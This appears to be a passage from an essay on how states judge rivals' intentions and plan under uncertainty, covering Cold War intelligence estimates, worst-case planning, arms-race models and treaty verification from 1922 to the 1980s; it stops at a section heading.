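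Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary until late 1987, wrote in 1990 that neither the missile treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that the Soviet Union had given up its "long-term aggressive designs". His starting point as a hawk doesn't fully explain this, because by Bayes' rule even a hawk should become slightly less suspicious after seeing actions that a peaceful state is more likely to take than a hostile one. To remain just as suspicious, he had to believe that a hostile Soviet Union was as likely to do these things as a peaceful one.

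American intelligence agencies had an argument for something close to that belief. Throughout 1987 and 1988 they held that Gorbachev's initiatives were tactical, and that he needed a rest from the arms race so that he could rebuild the troubled Soviet economy and eventually strengthen the armed forces. A hostile state in that position might make cuts, as in the third row of the table.

The agencies did not revise their view of Soviet aims until mid-1989, or their assessment of the military balance until late that year, after Soviet troops had started to go home. Five days after the Berlin Wall fell in November, they issued an estimate that still warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe. It was reasonable to wait for the troops to leave, because Gorbachev could have cancelled the withdrawal. But by late 1989 they were leaving, and the Soviet Union would have needed a long time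 to replace its disbanded tank divisions, whatever its motives.

### Can great powers read each other's intentions?

The political scientist Sebastian Rosato doubts that great powers can ever reliably judge each other's intentions. *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (Rosato 2014) argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a sound basis for doing so. He also wrote a shorter version for policymakers, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, published by International Security.

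Rosato notes that only a handful of people know a state's war plans, even in the United States. Observers therefore look for clues in a state's domestic politics, but he thinks these clues are poor. A state that only wants security may still attack, as France did in 1799. He also does not think that a shared ideology keeps the peace. In the First World War, Germany, which he counts as liberal, fought four other liberal great powers. In his view, democracies are no more peaceful than other states, because their leaders can shape public opinion on foreign affairs.

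He finds behaviour just as unhelpful. Great powers rarely make large cuts in their forces, because the cuts could leave them vulnerable and make them look weak. They have several missions, so they buy a mixture of weapons that reveals little about their plans. The League of Nations and the United Nations did not constrain their members enough for membership to prove anything about intentions. Past conduct is informative only if the same leader, with the same goals, faces the same conditions at home and abroad.

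Future intentions are even harder to judge, and Rosato concludes that intense competition between China and the United States is practically inevitable if China continues to rise.

Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) replied to Rosato in the same journal, in *Correspondence*, and Rostoks reports some of their main points. Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd objected that Rosato had set the standard too high. They argued that a rational state should cooperate once it is confident enough that the other side will do the same, which can be well short of near certainty. Mark Haas and John Owen questioned the alternative of relying on capabilities, noting that states often make major errors about those too. The bomber and missile gaps support this point. Haas has also argued that leaders feel less threatened by states whose ideology is close to their own.

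Rosato maintains his position in a 2021 book, where he argues that great powers mistrusted each other even in cases that other scholars cite as examples of trust, including the United States and the Soviet Union at the end of the Cold War. One chapter, *Against Optimism*, also challenges the argument that several weak clues can add up to a reliable one.

Some of this dispute is about evidence, and historians could in principle settle it by checking whether democracies start fewer wars with each other, whether treaties have restrained their members, and whether Washington trusted Moscow in 1988. The record on the last question is mixed. Weinberger and the intelligence agencies did not trust Gorbachev, but Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, who were in charge of American policy, largely did.

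No archive can settle the other dispute, about how much certainty a state needs. If a state must be nearly certain before it relaxes, Rosato is probably right that it will never be certain enough, since even two strong signals in the example above leave a 9 per cent chance that the rival is hostile. If a state only needs better-than-even odds, one strong signal may be enough. The right threshold depends on how much damage a mistake would do, which varies from case to case. A government must also be willing to treat its judgement as a probability. Friedman argues in *War and Chance* that foreign policy analysts can do this coherently and usefully, contrary to the common view that such numbers are too subjective to be worth anything.

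Rosato is most persuasive about the distant future. Gorbachev lost power in 1991, so even if Reagan judged him correctly, that judgement was no guide to what Vladimir Putin would do thirty years later. But governments can revisit many decisions within a year or two, and for those they don't need to know a rival's intentions thirty years ahead.

### Three attacks that surprised the experts

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Israeli military intelligence had watched both armies mass at the front, but the day before the attack it still rated the probability of war as low. Its analysts believed in what Israelis later called "the Concept", which held that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike Israeli air bases, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. The assumption about Egypt had probably been true for a while. But in late 1972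 President Anwar Sadat decided to fight with the weapons he had. He wanted his army to cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of land on the other side, under the protection of anti-aircraft missiles.

Before the October 1973 war, Israel already had the evidence it needed about Egypt's capabilities. If its leaders had acted on that evidence alone, they would have called up the reserves days earlier. But the Egyptian army often held exercises near the Suez Canal, and Israel could not call up its reserves every time. It had already gone on an expensive alert that spring for an attack that never came.

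Under the Concept, Israeli analysts inferred Egypt's intentions from its capabilities. They correctly judged that Egypt could not win an all-out war, but wrongly concluded that Sadat would not start a limited one.

The official inquiry, led by the president of Israel's Supreme Court, Shimon Agranat, blamed the analysts' stubborn attachment to the Concept. It also thought the government relied too much on military intelligence for its assessments and called for independent research units in the Foreign Ministry and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Military intelligence set up a small "devil's advocate" unit, whose job is to argue against the prevailing view.

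These reforms did not prevent another surprise attack fifty years later. On 7 October 2023, Hamas and other armed groups broke out of Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for such an attack more than a year earlier. In July 2023 an experienced analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

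The Israeli army and the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, investigated how they had failed to prevent the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, and published summaries in early 2025. The army found that its officers had believed that Hamas was deterred and preferred calm, and that rockets were the main threat from Gaza. They had expected any ground raid to cross the border in a few places, but the attackers crossed in dozens.

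Evidence about capabilities would have helped more here than in 1973, because guarding a border of about 60 kilometres costs much less than mobilising a country. But the officers did not believe the evidence they had. They thought Hamas did not want a major war, which made it easier to dismiss the group's plan as beyond its abilities.

The army concluded that it should defend the border against what an enemy can do, without counting on a warning of what the enemy intends. Military intelligence also ordered more training in Arabic and Islam for its staff, many of whom had been studying Hamas without knowing Arabic. These changes are sensible, but unlike the Agranat Commission, the army and the Shin Bet were judging their own conduct.

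Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, French and German officials could see the same troops around Ukraine as the Americans, but many doubted that Putin would attack. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would take an enormous toll and that Russia had other options.

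Better counts of Russian troops would not have helped, since the two sides barely disagreed about the numbers. The buildup was also consistent with a bluff, because Russia had massed forces near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then sent many of them home. A better estimate of how well the Russian forces would fight might even have made the doubters more confident that Russia would not invade. The French judged more accurately than the Americans how hard the war would be, but they wrongly assumed that Putin knew it too.

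Evidence of what Putin believed about his own army and about Ukrainian resistance would have helped most. Some details of the build-up were also more revealing than its size. In late January, American officials said that Russia had moved blood supplies for treating casualties towards the border. An army on exercise needs little blood, and red blood cells keep for only about six weeks.

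## Planning when intentions are unknown

Blood supplies moving towards a border give a few weeks' warning of an attack. A missile submarine takes years to build, so a government has to decide how many to order long before it can expect such clear evidence of a rival's intentions. It can prepare for the worst the rival might do, or it can weigh each possibility by how likely it is.

### Two rules for choosing

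A worst-case planner finds the most harmful outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome does the least harm. Decision theorists call this rule minimax. A planner who minimises expected loss multiplies the harm in each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the lowest total.

The two rules can lead to different choices. Suppose a state estimates a 5 per cent chance that its neighbour will attack in the next ten years. It can keep its present forces or pay for a large build-up that would limit the damage. The losses in the table are invented and include the cost of the arms and the harm from an attack.

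| Option | Loss if the neighbour stays peaceful (95%) | Loss if it attacks (5%) | Worst loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep present forces | 0 | 200 | 200 | 10 |
| Build up | 20 | 60 | 60 | 22 |

The build-up is better under the worst-case rule, because 60 is less than 200, but the present forces are better under the expected-loss rule, because 10 is less than 22. The expected losses are equal when the chance of attack is 12.5 per cent, and above that the build-up is better under both rules. A state using the expected-loss rule therefore doesn't need an exact probability. If an assessor could say only that the chance was between 2 and 10 per cent, the state would still keep its present forces, because the whole range is below 12.5 per cent.

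Minimising expected loss can mean spending more. If an attack on the present forces would cause a loss of 1,000 instead of 200, the state should build up its forces whenever the chance of attack is above about 2 per cent.

Worst-case planning appeals to governments that can't read a rival's intentions, because it needs no probabilities. But ignoring probabilities leads to strange choices. In the table, a planner following the rule would still choose the build-up if it cost 59 in peacetime and the chance of attack were one in a million. Planners can always imagine a worse outcome, so they also have to decide which ones to list. Leaving out the far-fetched ones requires a judgement about probability, so hardly anyone can follow the rule strictly.

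Planners sometimes leave out the good outcomes. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, both would spend a lot of money and neither would gain an advantage. The officer who wrote the memorandum therefore favoured building, but he never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

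American intelligence analysts leaned towards the worst plausible case during the Cold War. Garthoff explains in his chapter of the CIA's *Watching the Bear* that they thought this was prudent, because an underestimate could bring disaster and an overestimate would only mean too much insurance. They would have been right if the Soviet Union had built the same forces whatever the United States did, but if Soviet planners were reacting to American purchases, the extra weapons bought as insurance could add to the danger.

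### McNamara's warning

Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, recognized this problem only gradually. In December 1962 he advised President Kennedy to buy twice the estimated requirement for nuclear forces, according to a transcript reprinted in Michael Krepon's *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014).

By September 1967 Robert McNamara was warning newspaper editors in San Francisco about the results of such advice. According to Krepon's extracts, he told them that a build-up by either side, or even a realistic prospect of one, would trigger a reaction from the other, whatever either side intended. He called this the "action-reaction phenomenon" and said it fuelled the arms race.

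McNamara's main example was missile defence. Each superpower deterred the other by being able to destroy it in retaliation. If the United States built a defence that could stop most Soviet missiles, Soviet leaders would lose that ability and add missiles until enough could get through again. Both countries would spend a great deal without becoming safer. Yet the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) records that he used the same speech to announce a smaller missile defence against China.

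In *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara* (1967), an abridged text of his speech, McNamara still held that security depended on assuming "a worst plausible case". He doubted that the Soviet Union was trying to acquire a first-strike capability, meaning the ability to destroy American forces so thoroughly that they could not retaliate. But he thought the question was in a sense irrelevant, because the United States would keep enough forces to retaliate either way.

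### The greater-than-expected threat

McNamara's department planned against both the Soviet Union described in the national intelligence estimates and a more dangerous version, which officials called the higher-than-expected threat and later the greater-than-expected threat.

McNamara told President Johnson in *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965) that the Soviet Union might deploy a missile defence together with accurate multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several separate targets. He did not consider this likely, but he thought Soviet engineers could do it within ten years.

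The 1966 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* described the worst Soviet threat that McNamara thought worth hedging against. By the 1973 budget year, the Soviet Union might have 150 large missiles with six accurate warheads each and more than 4,000 defensive interceptors. He estimated that these forces would cost the Soviet Union about $30 billion over five years and raise its spending on strategic forces by about 40 per cent. He acknowledged that more extreme threats were possible, but considered them too unlikely to justify doing anything more.

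For the greater-than-expected threat, planners chose a case that was unlikely but not negligible, rather than the worst they could imagine, and prepared for it partly by keeping options open. In July 1968, McNamara's successor, Clifford, reported in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Clifford to President Johnson* (1968) that American forces were more than adequate against the expected threat, and that his recommended programme also provided timely options for meeting the greater one.

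The margin soon proved useful. In November 1965 the intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have between 300 and 360 missiles of its two newest types by mid-1968. A year later they raised the forecast to between 450 and 540. Another *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* pointed out that the Soviet build-up had exceeded the earlier forecast but not the higher-than-expected case, on which McNamara had based the American programme.

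But preparing for a large Soviet missile defence also had a downside. The United States developed MIRVs in response, since more warheads could overwhelm more interceptors. The Soviet Union only ever built a missile defence around Moscow, and the mysterious sites in its north-west turned out to be for shooting down aircraft. The United States began deploying MIRVs in 1970 anyway, and the Soviet Union followed in the middle of the decade. American planners soon worried that Soviet MIRVs could destroy most of their land-based missiles in a first strike. This fits McNamara's account well, although the United States also wanted MIRVs to hit more targets.

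### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who also pioneered mathematical weather forecasting, had put the idea of an arms race into equations between the world wars. If *x* and *y* are the arms levels of two states, he assumed that they change over time as follows:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left-hand side of each equation is how fast a state's arms are growing. The numbers *k* and *l* measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, while *a* and *b* measure restraint, mainly the burden of paying for existing arms. The last terms, *g* and *h*, stand for grievances or ambitions that would make a state build arms even if the other had none.

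The arms levels settle if *ab* is greater than *kl*, meaning the two sides' combined restraint outweighs their combined reaction. If *kl* is greater, and both states have some reason to arm, the levels grow without limit.

When the two states are identical, the race stops if *a* exceeds *k*, and each state's arms settle at *g* ÷ (*a* − *k*). With invented values of 0.25 for *a*, 0.20 for *k* and 5 for *g*, each state ends up with 5 ÷ 0.05, or 100 units of arms. If *k* rises to 0.24, each ends up with 500. A slightly more nervous pair of states can therefore end up with far more weapons, even when the race stops.

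Richardson described his equations as showing what people would do if they did not stop to think. He did not claim that leaders have to behave this way. The equations cover only the growth of arms, not how an arms race would lead to war.

### A matching example

Uncertainty about the other side's forces can lead two states to build up even when neither wants an advantage. In an invented example, two states hold 100 missiles each and both want parity. Each knows the other's total only to within 20 per cent, so to be safe it builds to the top of its estimate, which is 120. The top of each estimate is then 144, so both build to that, and then to about 173. After ten rounds, each has about 619 missiles.

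Now suppose each state feels safe with 80 per cent of its upper estimate, perhaps because its missiles are well protected and it only wants to be able to retaliate. Each round then multiplies both forces by 0.8 × 1.2, or 0.96, so they shrink from 100 to 96 and then to about 92. After 17 rounds they have halved.

In general, the multiplier is the share of the rival's force that a state thinks it needs, times one plus the error in its estimate. Forces grow if the multiplier is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. The next table shows how better information changes the multiplier.

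| Error in the estimate | State needs 100% of the upper estimate | State needs 90% | State needs 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.20 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 5% | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| None | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

If both states insist on full parity, better information slows the race but only perfect information stops it. With an error of 5 per cent, each state would have about 163 missiles after ten rounds, compared with 619 at 20 per cent. Better information matters most in the middle column, where cutting the error from 20 to 10 per cent makes the arsenals shrink instead of grow.

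States may also want much more than parity. In 1958 a study group of the National Planning Association, an American research body, supposed that the Soviet Union would need 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers. The West might then need half a million to destroy the Soviet ones. The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter replied in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974) that half a million missiles would have cost more than the American national product. Long before then, a government would find better uses for the money. In Richardson's terms, restraint grows as costs rise, so no state keeps multiplying its forces by ten.

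The example also treats building as instantaneous. Since missiles take years to deploy, a planner has to match a forecast of the rival's force rather than its current size. By the mid-1960s, satellites had largely solved the American problem of counting Soviet missiles. Wohlstetter found that estimates of missile launchers already under construction were on average within about 3 per cent of the truth. The large errors were in predicting what Moscow would build after those.

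### Wohlstetter's forecasts

McNamara's account suggests that American forecasts of Soviet forces were too high. To check, Wohlstetter collected 51 long-range forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers from US defence secretaries' annual statements to Congress between 1962 and 1971. He compared them with what the Soviet Union had deployed by the dates the forecasts covered.

| Weapon | Forecasts | Forecasts whose upper figure exceeded the actual number | Average mid-range forecast, as a share of the actual number |
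|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles | 11 | 2 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 3 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 2 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 2 | 77% |

In 42 of the 51 cases, the Soviet Union ended up with more weapons than the highest figure in the forecast. Comparing totals understates the forecasters' error, because many of the weapons already existed when they wrote. The Soviet Union added about three times as many intercontinental missiles as the middle of the forecast range implied.

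Wohlstetter suggests two causes for the underestimates. Officials were still embarrassed about the missile gap, so they leaned toward low forecasts. They also believed that a few hundred missiles were enough to destroy an enemy's cities, and assumed that Soviet leaders thought so too. McNamara said in April 1965 that there was no sign that the Soviets wanted a nuclear force as large as the American one. By 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,500 intercontinental missiles, about 50 percent more than the United States. As in the 1950s, officials had based a forecast of capabilities on a guess about intentions, but this time the guess was too optimistic.

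The 51 forecasts are not independent tests, because they cover four kinds of weapon over one decade, and a single mistaken belief about Soviet aims could have made most of them wrong. Wohlstetter claimed only that American officials sometimes guess high, sometimes low and sometimes right, not that they always guess low. This is enough to refute the view that they always exaggerated.

A writer in The New York Review of Books objected that over twenty years the Soviet threat had seldom turned out greater than the estimated worst case, and that officials tended to treat the worst case as the probable one. This conflicts less than it seems to with Wohlstetter's claim, which covered the number of launchers and aircraft but not the quality of the weapons. In the late 1960s American planners underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build, but they also prepared for accurate MIRVs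 and a nationwide missile defence that it did not have by the dates they feared.

In his second article, *Rivals, but No "Race"* (1974), Wohlstetter also argued, independently of the numbers, that a high estimate need not lead to a large response. McNamara had rejected a heavy missile defence because he expected the Soviet Union to be able to overwhelm it. Conversely, the United States spent heavily on air defences in the 1950s partly because it assumed that it would not face intercontinental missiles until the late 1960s. American spending on strategic forces had also fallen since about 1961, so Wohlstetter thought "race" was the wrong word.

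This is a good objection to treating the multiplier as a law. It is weaker against McNamara, whose missile defence example describes a reaction to one kind of weapon. Krepon thinks action and reaction were most pronounced when both sides were developing MIRVs and missile defences in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and again when new intermediate-range missiles appeared around 1980. *When the world's at stake*, a later critique in War on the Rocks, accepts that states react to each other's weapons but denies that this is the main reason for their defence decisions.

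Soviet behaviour supports the critic to some extent. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, complained that the Soviet Union built up whether the United States did or not. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *the soviet missile threat* (2008) quotes Pavel Podvig, who has studied Soviet records of the period and attributes the build-up mainly to the inertia of the military industry and the lack of anyone able to restrain it. In Richardson's equations this would mean a large *h* and a small *l*. American restraint would then have slowed the Soviet build-up only a little, but American build-ups would not have sped it up much either.

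### Team B

By the mid-1970s Soviet forces had been growing for a decade, and American officials disagreed about what the growth meant. In 1976 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board persuaded the CIA's director, George Bush, to let three panels of outsiders challenge the intelligence agencies' estimate. Two panels studied technical matters. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives and is the one people usually mean by "Team B" (Los Angeles Times, 1993).

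Team B's members thought CIA analysts relied too much on hard data about weapons and too little on what Soviet leaders wanted. They concluded that those leaders thought "first and foremost offensively rather than defensively" and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. Pipes, Van Cleave and their colleagues admitted that they had too little time and that their report had flaws, but they remained confident in their criticisms.

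Later evidence did not support several of Team B's claims. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had fewer than half that number. Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel* points out that the growth of Soviet arms production was already levelling off when Team B described the military effort as still accelerating.

Later evidence also contradicted the claim about winning a nuclear war. After the Cold War an American contractor interviewed former Soviet officials, and the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, published the results. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) reports that a 1968 study by the Soviet Defence Ministry found that the country could not win such a war even if it struck first. It also reports that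 no one in the leadership believed the official ideology that the country could survive one. Interviews given long after the event can be self-serving, but this account fits Gorbachev's willingness to give up forces. William Burr, an analyst at the archive, says that the CIA's own team also misunderstood Soviet nuclear thinking.

Team B's main mistake was to hold a view of Soviet intentions that no evidence could change. It found no sign that the Soviet Union could detect American submarines without using sound, but suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed a system that could. Like the agencies that later misjudged Iraq, Team B treated missing evidence as a reason for suspicion.

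This is different from worst-case planning, although it leads to similar purchases. A worst-case planner admits that he doesn't know what the rival wants and prepares for trouble anyway, whereas Team B thought it knew. Its confidence also came partly from how its sponsors chose its members. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* did not object to having outsiders review the estimates, but it criticised drawing the panel from only one part of the range of opinion. The committee did not try to judge which team was right about the Soviet Union.

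Some of Team B's criticisms were fair. The committee accepted several of them, especially on technical questions, and Wohlstetter's figures show that the agencies had underestimated Soviet missile numbers in the 1960s. In the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, a reviewer called the charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic" but agreed that the agencies put too little effort into understanding Soviet motives. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) introduces extracts from Team B's report with the claim that American assessments still suffer from some of the faults it identified. That may be right, but studying a rival's motives is useful only if analysts are prepared to find them less hostile than they feared.

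### Possibility and probability

Stephen Brooks's *Dueling Realisms* (1997) distinguishes theories of international politics that assume states respond to the mere possibility of attack from those that assume states respond to its probability. In the first kind of theory, a state arms against anyone who could hurt it and always puts military readiness ahead of long-term prosperity. In the second, a state will accept some military risk if an attack is unlikely and the economic gain is large enough.

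Canada is a difficult case for the first view. The United States could conquer it, but no Canadian government for generations has built its army around that danger. Rosato, who argues that uncertainty about intentions compels great powers to arm, is closer to the first view. He might reply that Canada is not a great power and could not defend itself anyway. But Britain and France could each destroy the other's cities with nuclear weapons, and neither plans its forces around the other.

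Brooks also points out that geography, military technology and the economic cost of war can make an attack unlikely, so its probability does not depend only on what leaders want. A government can therefore estimate the danger from a neighbour even if it knows little about that neighbour's intentions. For example, mountains along the border make an invasion harder whether or not the neighbour's leader is peaceful.

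McNamara's greater-than-expected threat was a compromise between the two approaches. Most careful planners probably do something similar, whatever they call it.

### When to plan for the worst

Planning for a bad case makes most sense when a state would not have time to respond after seeing the danger. McNamara thought the United States might detect a Soviet MIRV programme only about three years before the weapons were ready in large numbers, but new American missile submarines would take about four years to deliver, even if the navy diverted parts from other boats. A state in this position has to start some preparations before it has any evidence. Software can change with no visible warning, which is one reason to be cautious about relying on military AI pledges.

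A state's ability to recover from a mistake also matters. Jervis contrasts Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island with a stable government, so it could wait until an aggressor had shown what it wanted. Austria had strong neighbours and feared that revolutions elsewhere would spread, so if it waited to be sure of an enemy's plans, it might act too late. A state that can survive being cheated does not have to react to every ambiguous sign, and its neighbours have less reason to fear it.

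A cheap hedge can be worth buying even when the danger is small. Suppose the state in the first table could spend 2 on plans and spare parts that would reduce the loss from an attack from 200 to 100. At a 5 per cent chance of attack, the expected loss, including the 2 spent, would fall from 10 to about 7, so a planner who used probabilities would buy the hedge too. The United States often hedged by developing a weapon without buying it. In 1966, for example, McNamara recommended finishing the development of decoys to help the navy's Polaris missiles get past a missile defence, but he turned down the Joint Chiefs' request to buy them, which would have cost $333 million over five years.

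A hedge is much less useful if it makes the rival more dangerous. Burying missiles in concrete silos, or putting them in submarines, helps a state retaliate without making it harder for the other side to do the same. But McNamara argued that a missile shield over a state's cities, though it looks even more defensive, could lead the other side to build more missiles.

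## Choosing what a treaty should limit

Two states that fear each other's build-ups can agree to limit them. They then have to choose a unit, meaning what the treaty counts or measures. A missile treaty, for example, could limit the number of missiles, launchers or warheads, or the weight that the missiles can carry. Whichever unit they choose, the states can still build up something that the treaty doesn't limit.

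### Four tests for a unit

Negotiators prefer to limit things that each side can see from outside the other's territory. A state can then check compliance with its own satellites and sensors, which diplomats call national technical means, without its rival's permission. Whatever the treaty limits also has to be countable. Soldiers are a poor choice because reservists move in and out of active service.

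Inspectors must be able to tell a limited item from a permitted one, so finished guns are a better thing to limit than the lathes that make them. After the First World War, the victors restricted German arms production, and their inspectors had to separate ordinary machine tools from those meant for weapons, such as gun lathes. The online appendix to *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) reports that they found this difficult because many of Germany's 7,000 factories could make both kinds of goods.

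The limited item should also be slow to rebuild, because this makes breakout harder. Breakout means exceeding a limit quickly enough to gain an advantage before others can respond. If a battleship takes three or four years to build, other navies have time to react. If a state could replace the limited item in a month, its rivals would have to keep reserves ready and would gain little from the treaty.

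### Battleships in 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Britain and the United States could have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. The treaty defined tonnage as the weight of a ship ready for sea, with its crew and ammunition but without fuel or reserve boiler water, so that all five navies would measure it the same way.

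The treaty had no inspections, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) shows that the powers thought they could manage without them. Shipyards took several years to build these huge ships and worked in the open, where spies and newspapers could follow the work. The British Admiralty wrote in 1932 that on the number of ships and the size of their guns "there can be no real doubt as to the facts". It accepted that spies would miss a small excess in tonnage, but thought they would notice a large one.

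The Admiralty was too confident about guns. After the naval treaties lapsed at the end of 1936, Japan built the battleship *Yamato* behind screens and gave it 18.1-inch guns, which American intelligence believed were 16-inch for most of the war. Tonnage was also hard to check, and several Japanese heavy cruisers exceeded their treaty limit by a tenth or more. Of the things the treaties limited, outsiders could best check the number of large ships.

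### Launchers in 1972

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union produced two agreements in May 1972, known as SALT I. One restricted missile defences, and the other, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. A launcher is the silo or submarine tube that a missile is fired from. The United States had 1,054 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet Union had about 1,618, including those under construction. The agreement also allowed the United States up to 710 submarine tubes and the Soviet Union up to 950, if each retired older launchers to reach those figures.

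American satellites could count silos because a silo takes more than a year to dig and never moves. They could also watch submarines under construction. But they could not count spare missiles in a warehouse or see how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone. Launchers were therefore a substitute for the weapons both governments feared, and a fairly good one, since a missile without a launcher is of little use at the start of a war. Both sides promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide what the other side needed to see.

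### Tanks and aircraft in 1990

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which NATO and Warsaw Pact members signed in November 1990, limited five classes of weapons that an army would need for a rapid advance. The ceilings applied between the Atlantic and the Urals and were the same for each alliance. A further rule stopped any one country from holding much more than a third of the total for both alliances.

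| Class | Ceiling for each alliance | Ceiling for one country |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 |

The negotiators wrote definitions that an inspector could apply by measuring and weighing equipment. A battle tank, for example, had to weigh at least 16.5 tonnes and have a gun of at least 75 millimetres that could turn through a full circle. Because tanks can move and fit inside sheds, the parties could not rely on satellites alone to check compliance. They also exchanged lists of their equipment and admitted inspectors, within limits of time and place. By the end of 1995 they had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 pieces of equipment.

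### How much a state can afford to show

Inspectors who come to count tanks may learn other things, such as how well a base is guarded. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main reason arms control is rare. States could in principle detect almost any cheating if they let each other look everywhere. They don't, because a rival could use the information in an arms race or a war.

In their model, one state could arm in secret and another tries to stop it, either by force or by offering concessions in return for restraint. The state that could arm keeps to the deal only if

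δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, at which point everyone learns about it. τ is the chance that the other side detects the attempt if it has not succeeded. *S* is what the two states together gain from having a deal, and therefore the most that the cheater can lose when the deal collapses. *G* is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than under punishment. *k* is the cost of one round of arming, and δ, which is slightly below 1, discounts future gains. The left side is the expected penalty for cheating, and the right side is the expected profit.

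With invented values of 0.9 for δ, 0.2 for λ, 1 for *S*, 4 for *G* and 0.1 for *k*, the deal holds if τ is at least 0.61. If satellites alone would catch 70 per cent of attempts, the states need no inspections. If the new weapons were less decisive and *G* fell to 3.5, a detection rate of about 49 per cent would be enough. This is why Coe and Vaynman think a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, under which a few hidden weapons would matter much more because the other side has none.

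When satellites can't monitor a treaty well enough, inspections have to make up the difference. But the inspecting state must not learn so much that it would rather attack, or start arming, than keep the deal. The risk of cheating therefore sets a minimum for openness, and the risk of exposure sets a maximum. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. Suppose inspections must detect 61 per cent of attempts to cheat, but the host thinks that inspections able to detect more than 50 per cent would expose its defences. The two sides then can't agree, even if both would prefer a treaty to an arms race.

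Better satellites can close the gap by improving detection without letting anyone into a base. Negotiators can also choose to limit an item that is kept away from other secrets. Or a third party can inspect and report only whether the state has complied, although both sides have to trust it to be competent and discreet.

In the 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators closed a gap of this kind by changing the inspections. They wanted to eliminate intermediate-range missiles, which travelled on trucks and could evade satellites by moving at night. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and anywhere, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its factories. It later proposed access to one production plant, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. The Soviet leadership had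 meanwhile decided that its generals were hiding inefficiency more than military strength. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

Between the world wars, nobody found a similar solution for armies and air forces. France wanted inspections of Germany, but Britain feared that inspectors would also discover how small its own stocks of war material were, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned this, it would have had less faith in Britain's promise to defend it.

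Saddam Hussein had good reason to keep inspectors away from his bodyguards before 2003, but American officials thought Iraq's refusal to cooperate fully meant he must be hiding weapons. His Special Security Office was responsible for hiding weapons programmes, but it also guarded him. An inspector who questioned its staff could learn how to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams.

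In the model, if inspections revealed only whether each state was complying, two states could always make a deal, however hostile they were and however tempting it was to cheat. They would not need to trust each other's intentions, because each would catch the other's cheating in time.

Deciding how much detection is enough is harder. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. The treaty that followed later that year did not cover underground tests. Governments had chosen both inspection numbers according to how much doubt they would accept; seismologists could not derive either from their instruments. A politician who dislikes a treaty can therefore always ask for more certainty. Coe and Vaynman rely partly on what officials said about verification, and some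 of them may have cited it as a respectable reason to refuse.

### Silos and fermenters

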